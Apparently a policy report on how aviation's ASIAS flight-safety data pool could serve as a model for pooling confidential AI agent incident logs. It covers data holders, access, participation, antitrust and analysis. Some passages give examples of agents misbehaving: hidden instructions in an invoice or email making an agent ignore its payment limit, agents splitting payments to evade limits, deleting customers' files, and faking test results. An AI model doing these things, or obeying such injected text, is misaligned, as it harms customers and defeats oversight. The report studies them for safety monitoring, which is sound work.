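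The FAA agreed repeatedly that inspectors should get the trends. In 2009 it promised to find a way to send trends from employee reports to the field by December 2010, but it later moved the date to December 2015. It also accepted the 2013 auditors' recommendations to name an office responsible for passing on the trends, give inspectors protected access on a fixed schedule and tell them how to use what they received.

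The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still had no access to national trends. By then, according to the FAA, the pool had data from airlines responsible for 99 percent of operations. The FAA again accepted the auditors' recommendations.

Technology probably doesn't explain the delay of more than a decade, since MITRE was already producing combined figures for airlines. In its summary of the 2013 audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General attributed the restriction to "complex data protection agreements". The FAA had promised the inspectors access that its agreements with contributors made hard to provide.

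### Should inspectors see the trends?

The best argument for keeping inspectors out is that an inspector who has one airline's figures can compare them with a national trend and learn something about that airline, even though the trend doesn't identify any airline. Suppose, hypothetically, that an inspector knows from an airline's own summaries that 3% of its approaches are unstable. He can't tell from that figure alone whether the rate is bad. If he then learns that the national figure is 1.5%, he knows the airline's rate is twice the average.

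An inspector may also draw the wrong conclusion from an airline's figures. The airline might fly to more difficult airports than its competitors, or define an unstable approach more strictly. The enforcement protection for FOQA data would prevent the inspector from using the figures to punish the airline, but the inspector could still burden it with extra inspections. An airline that expected this would have a reason to loosen its definitions or stop contributing. The first guiding principle of ASIAS also limits the use of its data to system-wide safety issues, whereas an inspector oversees one airline.

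The case for letting inspectors see the data is stronger, at least for trends. The airline's own safety manager already has the comparison and should be acting on it. An inspector who saw the same figure could at most ask why it's high and look harder at the airline's approaches, which is part of an inspector's job. Some airlines already show inspectors their own data, which is far more revealing than a national average.

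Nobody knows whether airlines would leave if inspectors saw the trends. The business aviation association described a clean record, but inspectors had no access during that period, so the record can't show how airlines would have reacted to a more open system. The possible loss is also larger than the gain, since inspectors would get somewhat better targeting, but everyone would lose the pooled data if the airlines left. That is a reason to start with a few trends that draw on many airlines and to keep individual records closed, but it doesn't justify delaying the experiment for ten years.

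### Who could hold agent data?

Whoever holds AI agent data would need to satisfy companies that fear regulators, rivals and hackers. The table compares four kinds of organisation that might hold it.

| Candidate | Enforcement power | Funding | Competence | Security | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded centre | None | Long contract with a government sponsor | Experienced with confidential data; would need more AI specialists | Strong | No stake in AI products, but depends on its sponsor |
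| Government AI institute | Usually none, but belongs to the government | Public budget, which politicians can cut | Strong at testing models | Strong, but other agencies may ask for the data | Independent of companies; exposed to changes of government |
| Industry body | None beyond its own membership rules | Members' fees | Can borrow the people who know the logs best | Borrowed staff may take secrets back to their employers | Weak |
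| Independent evaluator | None, but can damage a company's reputation | Donations, grants or fees | Strong at studying agents; usually small | Hard for a small organisation to afford | Good if developers don't pay it |

Giving the data to a government AI institute has two drawbacks, although the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain seem like natural choices because both study advanced models and neither is a regulator. First, the data would be in the government's hands, so keeping a promise not to share them could mean refusing a request from a prosecutor or a minister. Second, governments change their minds about what these institutes are for, as they did in 2025 when both institutes were renamed to reflect new priorities. Such changes could disrupt a data pool, which must count the same things for years before its trends mean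 anything.

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest developers fund, could start sooner than anyone else. Its members' engineers know what the logs contain and could agree on a common format. But if the data showed that agents running on one member's model deleted customers' files three times as often as agents running on other members' models, the body would have to warn everyone about a company that helps pay for it. The businesses that use the agents might have no vote. Airlines also have a lot of influence over ASIAS, but they share the board with unions, manufacturers and the FAA.

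An independent evaluator has a different problem, because its main work is to tell the public how models behave. Suppose METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, learned from a company's confidential logs that an agent often faked its test results, and then had to publish an assessment of the same model. It would have to either break its promise to the company or publish an assessment it knew to be too favourable. A large organisation could have separate teams handle the confidential data and the public assessments, but a small one would struggle to keep the two apart. Evaluators would be more useful as visiting experts on a single approved study, under rules like those FAA inspectors accept when they join one.

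That leaves a federally funded centre, which is probably the best of the four. It can't punish contributors, has no AI product to sell and can plan beyond the next budget. Its sponsor could also be an agency with no power to punish AI companies, which would improve on ASIAS, where the FAA both sponsors MITRE and regulates the airlines. NIST is an obvious candidate. It set up a federally funded centre for cybersecurity in 2014 and chose MITRE to run it.

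Such a centre would still face two difficulties that MITRE doesn't have with flight data. Analysts will want to use language models to read the text in agents' logs, but sending one developer's logs to another developer's commercial model would give them to a competitor. The centre would therefore have to run models on its own machines, and those might be less capable than the best commercial ones.

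The logs would also be more useful to criminals than flight data. Nobody can learn how to cause a fast descent from a recording of one, but an agent's log may contain the exact wording of an email that got it to ignore its payment limit. An attacker could send the same email to every company that uses the agent. The centre should therefore store facts extracted from the logs, rather than the logs themselves, wherever it can, and keep any working examples of attacks in a separate system that very few people can open.

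A European bank may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send records derived from its customers' business to a US centre funded by the US government. ASIAS offers the start of a solution, because it has shared its detailed definitions and combined results with regional safety groups in the Americas and Asia without passing on airlines' records. Holders of agent data in different countries could do the same. They would have to agree on what to count, but each could keep its contributors' data in its own country.

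### Access rules for agent data

A board separate from the data holder should decide how to use the data. Like USAST, it could have two chairs, one from industry and one from government. Its members should include developers, businesses that deploy agents, and someone to represent the staff and customers who appear in the logs.

The board would need tighter limits than its aviation counterpart, because a chart that combines data from only four developers reveals a lot about each one. Board members from the developers should therefore approve the questions and read the written findings, but not see the underlying figures.

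Because there are so few AI developers, trends shared with inspectors could also reveal more about individual companies than they do in aviation. An inspector can learn about his airline from a national trend only if he already has that airline's own figures, but a trend drawn from four AI developers could identify one of them without other data. A regulator should start with written findings and use its own legal powers to obtain a company's original logs. It could receive numerical trends once enough businesses contributed, provided the figures didn't mostly describe one developer's model.

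The first agreement that companies sign should specify what the regulator will get, how often and from whom. A company that dislikes the regulator's access can then refuse to join at the start, before anyone depends on its data. Drafters could easily put these terms off because there are no inspectors for AI agents yet. The FAA's inspectors were still waiting for access more than ten years after the agency's first deadline, because the airlines had joined on other terms.

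## Getting companies to take part

No law requires US airlines to contribute to the ASIAS data pool. The FAA requires aggregate data from approved FOQA programmes, but it only encourages airlines to share data with the pool. Nearly all the large airlines do, but they took years to join, and the membership figures have always made the pool look more complete than it is.

### Members and coverage

Accounts of the first year differ. MITRE says that four airlines agreed to share their data in October 2007, ASIAS says that seven signed agreements, and the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General counted 11 original members. The counts may refer to different stages of the same launch. There were 44 member airlines by January 2013 and 45 in 2020. MITRE counted 46 for the 15th anniversary, and an undated list on the ASIAS website now has 45.

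The number of airlines has barely changed since 2013 because there were few left to recruit, and mergers reduce the count. Most of the recent growth has come from other kinds of operators. Fifteen business aviation operators had joined by August 2015. The website now lists 161 operators from general aviation and on-demand charter, plus 17 that fly helicopters.

In 2013, members flew about 95% of US airline flights, but the pool held flight data for only about 41%. The 95% included all flights by member airlines that sent only pilots' written reports. Of the 44 members, 39 sent pilots' reports and 24 sent flight data, while another 12 were waiting for MITRE to connect their flight-data (FOQA) programmes. Some members' older aircraft had no suitable recorder, and some recordings were lost before they reached the pool.

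MITRE thought that 41% was a large enough sample to represent US airlines, but it was more worried about which flights were missing. The pool had no flight data for several types of aircraft, including the Saab 340, the Beech 1900 and two versions of the Dash 8, all small propeller aircraft that regional airlines used. Some of the missing types made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year. More recordings from Boeing 737s would not have revealed a problem with the Saab's controls. A larger version of the Dash 8 crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people.

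MITRE now says that members fly over 99% of US airline operations. That figure is comparable with the 95%, not the 41%.

A pool of agent data could easily have the same gap. Suppose a developer joins and sends records from its own coding product, but most of its model's work happens in other companies' products, whose logs it never sees. The pool would list the developer as a member but lack records of most of what its model does. The data holder should publish both the number of members and the share of agent activity for which it has usable logs.

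### Which airlines stayed out

After the Buffalo crash, Congress told the FAA to report which airlines used voluntary safety programmes and why the others didn't. The FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011) lists all 94 airlines and shows which programmes each one used. Only 33 had FOQA, but they operated about three-quarters of the aircraft in the table, so the airlines without it were mostly small.

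A year later, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA and Industry Are Advancing the Airline Safety Act* (2013) found the same pattern:

| Aircraft in fleet | Airlines | With FOQA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 24 | 22 | 92% |
| 16 to 50 | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| 15 or fewer | 41 | 5 | 12% |

Airlines without FOQA gave the FAA 76 reasons for not having it. Of these, 45 concerned the airline's small size, the cost, or aircraft that were too old or lacked the equipment. Another 12 were that a programme was on the way, and four involved disagreements with unions. No airline cited the confidentiality of the data, although it had dominated the argument over the FAA's rule ten years earlier.

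Size doesn't explain every case. Federal Express, with 376 aircraft, and SkyWest, with 295, also had no FOQA programme in January 2011.

In the 1990s, the FAA bought the recorders for its first demonstration project. It later planned a demonstration for small airlines, knowing that money was the obstacle to their taking part, but never ran it, citing a lack of funds.

### What moved the others

The first incentive was legal protection. The FAA expected the enforcement protection in its 2001 rule to encourage more programmes, and the number of US airlines with FOQA rose from four in 1997 to 20 in 2008. Recorders also improved over those years, so the rule wasn't the only cause of the increase.

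Airlines that already had FOQA programmes named 51 benefits to the FAA, and only one was protection from enforcement. The most common answers were that the data improved training and procedures, and that they revealed trends. An airline that records nothing has no recordings to protect, so protection removes a reason to stay out but doesn't give the airline a reason to spend money on a programme.

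Most airlines found that reason in their own operations. Only two of the 51 answers mentioned industry-wide trends. The airlines were describing FOQA, not ASIAS, but they built programmes that were useful to them before they shared the resulting data, and that order matters for anyone copying the arrangement.

ASIAS introduced its first benchmarks in 2010, so the earliest member airlines joined before they could compare themselves with an industry norm.

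A small operator has more to gain from these comparisons than a large airline does, because its own figures are mostly noise. AeroSafety World's *Peripheral Vision* (2015) quotes Steve Charbonneau, who chaired the business aviation association's safety committee, as saying that 1,000 flights a year is a lot for a business operator. If one approach in 200 is unstable, an operator with that many flights should expect five unstable approaches a year, but by chance it could easily have two one year and eight the next. An airline with a million flights should expect 5,000, give or take about 70, so unlike the small operator, it can tell from its own data whether its flying has changed.

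Charbonneau used the pooled data to study the risk of overrunning a runway at Chicago Midway. He could see which runways had the problem, something he would never have learned from his own flights.

Yet he thought the best part of membership was InfoShare, where airlines and other operators describe their problems and what they did about them. About 800 people attended in 2015. Business operators couldn't go unless they joined ASIAS. Joining was free, but members had to keep supplying at least one kind of de-identified safety data and couldn't use what they learned for commercial, competitive, punitive or legal purposes.

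### The call to action

The Buffalo crash added public pressure. In June 2009 the head of the FAA met airlines and unions, then wrote to every airline asking for a written commitment to a list of safety practices that included FOQA and ASAP. AeroSafety World (2009) reported in October that 93% had replied. The FAA (2009) later put the figure at 82%, and said those airlines operated 99% of the aircraft. Airlines that had both programmes, or said they intended to, operated 94% of the aircraft.

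Margaret Gilligan, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told a Senate subcommittee in February 2010 that the agency had approved 12 new FOQA programmes since July. She took this as evidence that the call had worked. Some of the 12 must have been under way already, since a programme takes months to prepare. But the share of airlines with FOQA rose from 31% in December 2009 to 43% in January 2012, a fast increase for a programme that had existed for 14 years.

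Some airlines were slow to start the programmes they had promised. Airlines operating 94% of the aircraft said that they had FOQA and ASAP or intended to introduce them, but about a year later, roughly a quarter of the aircraft still belonged to airlines without FOQA.

Small airlines also came under pressure from the large airlines that hire them to fly many shorter routes. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that many large airlines were taking steps to make these regional partners adopt their safety practices, and the FAA encouraged both groups to review FOQA and ASAP data together. Regional airlines rely on large ones to fill their aircraft, so they can ignore a request from the FAA more easily than one from a large airline.

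Companies that join voluntarily can also leave. American and Delta had both dropped out of ASAP by 2009, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, which described the programme as a contentious issue between airlines and pilots' unions. Both airlines had rejoined by January 2011. Comair was also taking part by then, three years after it gave its employees' reports to the Lexington families' lawyers.

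### Would a requirement have worked better?

Most of the world chose to require flight data monitoring rather than rely on volunteers. By 2004, the 188 countries in the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had agreed to make it a standard for some commercial aircraft (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). The ICAO standard applies to aeroplanes over 27,000 kg, and ICAO recommends monitoring above 20,000 kg. The European rule also uses the 27,000 kg limit. Britain kept that rule after leaving the EU, and the UK CAA's *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* states that it applies to every aircraft above the limit, not just those the airline selects.

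A rule like this would have closed only some of the American gaps in 2009. The Dash 8 that crashed near Buffalo had a maximum weight of about 29 tonnes, so Colgan would have had to monitor it. The four types named above as missing from the pool all weigh less than 20 tonnes, so neither the standard nor the recommendation would have added their flights.

A legal duty also doesn't guarantee that an airline monitors its flights well, because the airline can technically comply by collecting recordings and doing very little with them. Almost twenty years after the international standard, EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* (2024) proposed changes to improve how European airlines ran their monitoring programmes.

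The voluntary and mandatory approaches are only partly comparable, because the international rule requires an airline to monitor its own flights but not to share the results. Data4Safety, the European pool, also relies on members who choose to join. Europe therefore made monitoring compulsory and left pooling voluntary, while the United States left both voluntary and still got nearly all its airlines to join its pool.

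Accident rates can't show which approach is safer. Fatal airline accidents are so rare in both places that one crash can reverse the ranking, and the two places also differ in their airports, weather and fleets. The requirement is most likely to help at medium-sized airlines with jets. In the United States, fewer than half of the airlines with 16 to 50 aircraft had FOQA in 2012, and many of their aircraft would have been above the weight limit.

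### Carmakers, hospitals and oil companies

Three other US industries have tried something similar. The health care law dates from 2005, so it drew on aviation's older reporting systems, not ASIAS.

| | Cars: Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) | Health care: patient safety organisations | Offshore energy: SafeOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | MITRE | Dozens of separate organisations | Bureau of Transportation Statistics |
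| Legal basis | Agreements between the members and MITRE | 2005 Act, which gives a privilege in court | Federal law on confidential statistics |
| Participation | Eight carmakers in the first major study | 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, as of a 2019 review | Voluntary for near misses, compulsory for some equipment failures |
| Result or failure | Measured how well automatic braking works | National database opened ten years late | Cannot easily tell safe operators from silent ones |

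PARTS began in 2018 as a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Each carmaker gives MITRE a list of its vehicles and the safety features on each. MITRE matches the lists to police crash reports and publishes only combined results. The first major study, in 2022, covered 47 million vehicles and found that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning roughly halved rear-end crashes. A second study, in 2025, covered about 98 million vehicles and found that newer systems worked better than older ones.

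No carmaker had enough crashes of its own to answer the question so precisely. But every member would also want the answer. The study compared cars with and without a feature that all of them sell, and it didn't rank brands. PARTS is good evidence that rivals will pool data about whether a safety measure works, but weaker evidence that they will pool data about their own failures. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving rather than relying on PARTS for that data, and it publishes the reports with the companies' names.

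**Patient safety organisations** have the strongest legal protection of the three, because the 2005 Act makes hospitals' analyses privileged. Hospitals have been able to join since about 2009. Ten years later, inspectors at the Department of Health and Human Services found that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, worked with one. Nearly all of those hospitals said it was valuable. Many of the others thought it would duplicate their existing safety work.

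The national pool did worse. The 2005 Act provided for a network of databases to combine the organisations' reports, but the network didn't open until 2019. The organisations had collected reports in different formats, and nobody could make them convert their records or pass them on. Privilege in court didn't solve this, and hospitals were left with dozens of small pools, each of which might contain only one case of a rare error.

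**SafeOCS** covers oil and gas operations in federal waters. It followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, which killed 11 workers. The safety regulator didn't want to hold the data itself, so it asked the Bureau of Transportation Statistics to do it. By law, bureau staff who disclose a company's information can face up to five years in prison, and no one may use the information for enforcement.

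SafeOCS began as a voluntary system for reporting near misses. In 2016 the regulator made it mandatory to report failures of blowout preventers, the valves meant to seal a well in an emergency, and had operators send those reports to the bureau, like the near-miss reports. Companies have to report these failures, but the regulator sees only combined results, so data can be confidential even when reporting is mandatory.

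Compulsory reports are still incomplete. Several operators with active rigs reported no failures in 2017, which could mean that their equipment was unusually reliable or that they didn't report the failures they had. The bureau has looked for unreported failures in the routine activity reports that operators file on each well.

### What an AI developer would gain

A large developer has less to gain from pooled statistics than a small one because it has more data of its own. Airlines need pooled statistics less than business jet operators do for the same reason. A developer whose customers make a billion tool calls a month can measure most event rates by itself. In the hypothetical pool of four developers, the largest would supply 60% of the events and learn the least from the combined data.

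A developer would gain more from descriptions of new problems. If an invoice with hidden instructions can make one company's agent ignore its payment limit, the same invoice will probably work on other companies' agents, because the models are trained on similar text and use similar tools. A developer that hears about the trick early can test its own agent before such an invoice arrives.

Developers also share a reputation to some extent. After a crash, some passengers avoid all airlines, not just the one involved. If one company's agent empties a customer's bank account, banks may stop buying agents from any developer.

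Businesses that use agents resemble the small operators. A firm whose agent makes 2,000 payments a month, with one forbidden attempt in every 1,000, will see about two forbidden attempts a month. From so few, it can't tell whether its rate is normal or whether a new setting has made things worse. It could tell by comparing itself with a benchmark from 200 similar firms, and it might learn in a closed meeting what the others did. These firms should be the easiest members to recruit if joining is nearly free. Judging by the airline figures, many won't join if they first have to build monitoring they can't afford. Harness makers could help by including the event checks in their products, which would cost far less than fitting a recorder to an old aircraft.

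Large customers could get the remaining companies to join. A bank that buys agents from a small supplier can make membership a condition of the contract, much as big airlines pressed their regional partners to join. Insurers could offer members lower premiums. Either would probably persuade a company faster than an appeal to the common good.

### Why rivals may not want to share

Airlines generally avoid advertising that they are safer than their competitors, partly because the claim reminds passengers that aircraft crash. AI companies, however, compete on safety. Business customers ask which agent makes fewer mistakes, and developers can charge more for agents that can work for hours without supervision. If a leaked figure showed that one company's agent deletes files three times as often as a rival's, the rival would quickly use it in sales presentations.

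How sensitive the data are depends on what a developer shares. An event rate and the number of calls behind it are useful to a competitor's salespeople, and the number of calls also shows how much business the developer has. A description of a hazard, such as the invoice with hidden instructions, reveals much less if the developer of the agent it fooled isn't named. The repair may be the most valuable information, because a developer that has spent a year making its agent resist such invoices would be giving that work to its competitors.

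Companies could sensibly start by sharing events that embarrass nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Reporting is voluntary, but airlines aren't blamed for these collisions. For agents, the nearest equivalent is an attack from outside, such as a malicious web page. Once companies trusted the organization holding the data, they could move on to sharing their agents' own errors.

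Developers might also stay out if the holder publishes every warning, because they could read the warnings without contributing. Withholding warnings from non-members would be worse, because the people whose files an agent deletes had no say in whether its developer joined. ASIAS has a reasonable compromise, in which important findings reach everyone through FAA safety alerts, but only members get benchmarks, detailed results and InfoShare.

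### What antitrust law permits

Competitors who meet in private to exchange data will worry about antitrust law. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't forbid companies to share information, and courts usually judge an exchange by its likely effect on competition. They are most suspicious when companies in an industry with few sellers share current prices, wages or production plans.

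Event counts are very different from prices, but courts worry about information sharing in an industry with four large developers. Until 2023, federal antitrust enforcers had a published test for surveys of prices and costs in health care, which other industries also followed. They wouldn't normally challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure came from at least five contributors, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew the test as outdated. The invented pool of four developers would have failed it because there were too few contributors and one supplied 60% of the events. The test was never meant for safety data, but a cautious lawyer would still start with it.

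The greater danger is in what companies agree to do with the findings. Two cases against carmakers began with technical cooperation that sounded public-spirited. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust any better than the law required.

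Developers can therefore tell one another, through the holder, that agents split large payments to get under a limit. Each developer should decide alone how to respond. They shouldn't discuss prices, customers or release dates, and they should never agree on a maximum level of safety.

A joint promise to hold back a dangerous feature until somebody fixes it is harder to judge. It might prevent harm, but it is also an agreement among rivals not to sell something. The companies could ask the Justice Department to state, in a business review letter, whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter wouldn't stop a customer or a state from suing, but an antitrust exemption from Congress would. The 2015 law on sharing cyberattack data contains such an exemption, though only for cybersecurity.

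### What to require and what to leave voluntary

Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine industries and concluded that few systems manage both to teach an industry and to hold companies to account. People won't describe their mistakes freely to someone who may fine them. They suggest that policymakers who want both may need separate systems. Applied to agents, that would put the compulsory and voluntary parts in different hands:

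| Part of the arrangement | Required or voluntary | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of payments, deletions, changes to access and changes to outside systems | Required above a threshold | International rule on flight data monitoring |
| Run event checks on those logs | Required above a threshold | The same rule |
| Report serious harm to an authority | Required | California's and the EU's AI laws |
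| Report failures of a few critical safeguards to the neutral holder | Required, but confidential | SafeOCS |
| Share event records and counts with the pool | Voluntary at first | ASIAS |
| Explain near misses | Voluntary | ASAP |

Requiring companies to keep and check their own logs would address the problem that held back small airlines. It would also be fairer to careful companies, which now pay for monitoring that their competitors skip. Aviation regulators based their threshold on aircraft weight because it is easy to measure and roughly tracks the number of people on board. For agents, the number of risky actions per month would be a better measure than company size, since a small firm's agent can move a lot of money. Any threshold will exclude some cases, as the weight limit does with the Saab 340.

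Explanations should stay voluntary, because an engineer who is legally required to fill in a form can still leave out what she really thinks went wrong.

The hardest choice is whether to require companies to share their event records. ASIAS would still have been useful if a few airlines had refused to join, since even Delta, the largest in the 2011 table, had only about 11% of the aircraft. A pool of four AI developers would lose most of its events if the developer with 60% of them declined to join. That developer would know this and could demand weaker rules in return for joining.

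Congress could make refusal less attractive by setting a deadline. Companies would have, say, three years to build a voluntary pool with usable logs for 80% of risky agent actions. If they fell short, the law would automatically require them to submit the counts, with the same confidentiality. The target would have to measure coverage rather than membership, because companies could meet a membership target by signing up and sending very little.

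## Analysing the pool and turning findings into safety measures

By January 2013, ASIAS had access to recordings of more than 9 million flights and 136,000 written reports, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. No team of analysts could read more than a small fraction of these records, so analysts have to decide which questions to investigate.

### Five kinds of analysis

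The ASIAS programme plan from that year lists five kinds of analysis:

| Analysis | What it tells safety teams | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known-risk monitoring | Whether a familiar danger is becoming more common | Unstable approaches per month |
| Benchmarks | How one airline compares with the others | An airline's rate of terrain warnings beside the combined rate |
| Assessment of safety measures | Whether a remedy worked | Terrain warnings before and after a change of route |
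| Vulnerability discovery | Whether there is a danger that nobody has defined | Flights whose paths look unlike the others into the same airport |
| Directed study | Why a particular problem happens | Collision warnings near busy airports |

Software can do most of the monitoring. Once analysts have worked out a query, they can rerun it on each new batch of data.

Airlines had trouble with the first benchmarks. *Common Cause* (Rosenkrans, 2009) reports that Southwest Airlines knew its approaches were becoming more stable, but could only guess whether its rate was good or merely better than before. The benchmark would show this, provided that ASIAS and Southwest were measuring the same thing on the same flights. Checking this took the airline longer than it expected. Even terrain warnings were hard to compare, because the warning systems on different aircraft had different data problems and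 analysts had to discard false alerts.

Analysts can look for unknown dangers by comparing flights with one another instead of with a fixed limit. If one aircraft's path into an airport looks different from the rest, experts try to find out why, although the path may turn out to be safe. ASIAS now uses machine learning to look for patterns and also searches the data for problems that people raise at InfoShare meetings.

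A directed study takes much longer, and its team of specialists works with data closer to the raw records than anything members can see on the website. ASIAS had completed seven of these studies by January 2013 and ten by August 2015, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. At that pace, the board's choice of subjects matters a good deal. Yet in 2021 the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA still had no robust process for prioritizing requests for analysis.

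### The terrain warnings in Northern California

Airliners carry a terrain awareness and warning system that compares their position and path with a stored map of the ground. If a collision looks possible, the pilots hear a warning such as "Terrain, Terrain" and should climb away immediately. In the late 2000s, crews approaching airports near mountains, including some in Northern California, reported warnings that seemed wrong or overcautious. The FAA worried that pilots would learn to ignore the warnings. Some Southwest crews had already begun to ignore them and continue their approaches because they saw no hazard.

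In December 2007 the ASIAS board approved a study of these warnings, its first directed study. An airline's recordings could show where its own aircraft were when the warnings sounded, but they couldn't show what controllers were doing with the traffic. The analysts therefore combined several sources, as Rosenkrans described in 2008:

1. Flight recordings gave the location of each warning, and the warnings fell into clusters.
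2. Terrain maps from a space shuttle mission and the US Geological Survey gave the aircraft's height above the ground.
3. Radar tracks showed the routes that aircraft had followed.
4. Air traffic control data gave the minimum vectoring altitude, the lowest altitude to which a controller may direct an aircraft by radar in a given area.

When the analysts laid one day's radar tracks over one of these areas, they found at least six arrivals from the east that had dropped below the minimum. Arrivals like these had set off the warnings. Controllers had given some crews sharp turns and fast descents, which made it hard to level off in time.

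The minimum altitudes were also part of the problem. They keep aircraft 1,000 or 2,000 feet above obstacles, but the warning system also reacts to how fast the ground is getting closer. An aircraft could therefore follow its controller's instructions and still set off a warning. Don Gunther, Continental Airlines' head of safety and a co-chair of the ASIAS board, said the FAA had designed several of the minimums badly. He didn't think airlines would have discovered this from their own data, and only the FAA could fix it.

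The study led to three remedies. The FAA would re-examine the minimum altitudes at the worst sites and change them where necessary. Airlines and the FAA would create approach routes that aircraft follow with their own navigation equipment. These routes vary less than those a controller improvises, and Oakland was the test airport for them. Airlines would update the warning software and fit satellite positioning. Jay Pardee of the FAA expected the three remedies together to eliminate more than 98% of the unnecessary warnings.

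The FAA then looked for the same combination of terrain, routes and warnings at every US airport certified for airline service, and found similar problems at others. CAST's *TAWS and RNAV Visual or Other Procedures* (2018) describes the later stages. In the year to August 2014, 32 airports had at least three warnings and a rate above 5 per 100,000 flights. For each one, the airlines and the FAA looked for clusters of warnings near high ground and checked whether anyone was already planning a better route. If nobody was, one airline could lead the design, and the airlines' trade association would post the approved route on a server for others to use.

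CAST closed the work in August 2017, nearly ten years after the study began. The analysts had nearly finished their part within five months. Designing, approving and introducing the changes took most of the time.

### How CAST chooses a measure and tracks it

CAST's members decide by consensus and then carry out what they have volunteered to do, but CAST can't order anyone to act. Members first agree on the problem and the possible remedies, then set priorities and try to fit the chosen remedies into work already under way. In a presentation on its strategy, CAST plots the cost of its plan against the share of risk the plan should remove.

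The terrain measures were cheap by aviation standards. CAST estimated the cost of the new approach routes at $450,000. According to CAST's *Minimum Vectoring Altitude (MVA) Reevaluation* (2018), the altitude changes needed the equivalent of two full-time staff. For each measure, CAST publishes a document that names the organisations responsible for every step, with a deadline. Gunther warned that any change is itself a threat, so each airline has to check a proposed measure for side effects before adopting it.

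Some findings have no easy remedy. The second directed study examined cockpit alerts that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The analysts mapped 38,100 of these alerts from about 3 million flights and could see the effects of closely spaced runways and of small aircraft and helicopters flying near airliners. Pardee said reducing unnecessary alerts would be hard, especially in the crowded Northeast, because the obvious solution was to redesign the airspace.

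Analysts compare the trend before and after CAST introduces a measure. For the terrain warnings, CAST set a target in advance. Every airport certified for airline service had to have fewer than three warnings, or a rate below 5 per 100,000 flights, for two data periods in a row. But the reason CAST gave for closing the work was that warnings had decreased at all the airports it was monitoring, which is a looser standard because an airport can improve and still miss the target.

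Small counts can also fall by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airport has 60,000 flights a year and a constant true rate of 5 warnings per 100,000 flights. It will average three warnings a year, but in any one year there is a 42% chance of fewer than three. CAST chose its airports because their recent counts were high, so some would probably have improved the next year even if nobody had done anything. Requiring two good years in a row reduces the chance of a false success to 18%, so the original target was sensible.

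Luck is unlikely to explain a fall at every airport, though, if CAST was still monitoring most of the 32, so something had probably improved. The cause is harder to identify because the airlines were updating their software while the FAA was changing altitudes and routes.

### Has sharing data reduced accidents?

The most often quoted figure is the 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. MITRE quotes its ASIAS programme manager as saying that CAST "reduced the fatality risk" by this amount in its first ten years, but FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

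Almost none of the credit for the 83% can belong to ASIAS, because the pool opened in October 2007 and its first study was still unfinished in April 2008. CAST worked mainly from past accidents in those years. The 83% is therefore evidence for a government-industry team that agrees on remedies and carries them out, rather than for pooling routine data.

MITRE does not show how it calculated the figure. Researchers often measure fatality risk as the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will be killed. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and an accident that kills 1% of them counts as 0.01. Few accidents go into such a figure, so a single crash can change it substantially. If a country had the equivalent of six total losses in one period and one in the next, with the same number of flights in each, the risk would fall by 83%. With one more total loss in the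 second period, it would fall by 67%.

Flying was also getting safer everywhere. The Flight Safety Foundation reports these worldwide estimates of a passenger's risk of death:

| Period | Risk |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |

The risk roughly halved each decade before ASIAS existed. In the decade after, it fell by about two-thirds, but that figure is global, and most of the world's airlines don't contribute to ASIAS. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) reports a similar long-term trend in the US, where commercial aviation safety improved more than 40-fold over several decades.

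Researchers can't make the ideal comparison, between airlines that shared data and similar airlines that didn't, because nearly all the large airlines joined, those that stayed out were mostly small, and CAST offers its measures to everyone. CAST's second goal, to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025, might have been a better test because ASIAS was running throughout. But a single accident can also swing that result, and the Washington collision happened in January 2025, the final year of the period.

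The auditors offered more direct evidence in 2013. They counted 76 CAST safety measures since 2007, of which only five came from confidential ASIAS data. But Pardee had already spoken of 70 CAST measures in the spring of 2008, so most of the 76 probably date from before the pool had produced anything. Five in about five years is modest, but it may be a large share of the new measures.

A measure can also be worth its cost without visibly reducing accidents. The Department of Transportation values a prevented death at roughly $13 million. At that value, a $450,000 set of approach routes pays for itself if it has a 1 in 2,900 chance of preventing a crash that would kill 100 people. That effect is too small to detect in accident statistics. This calculation leaves out the cost of running ASIAS, which is shared across all studies.

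Pooling flight data has probably made flying somewhat safer, though nobody knows how many accidents it has prevented. The best evidence for a benefit is the terrain study, in which the pooled data exposed a fault that no single airline could have found or fixed.

### The slow move towards prediction

In 2000, GAO warned that the government's safety work focused on the causes of past accidents, which might not be the causes of future ones. The FAA wanted ASIAS to address this by finding risks before they led to an accident. It called this "prediction", meaning that analysts would estimate how often aircraft get into a dangerous condition, such as flying too close to another aircraft, and how often the smaller events leading up to it happen. They would not try to forecast particular crashes.

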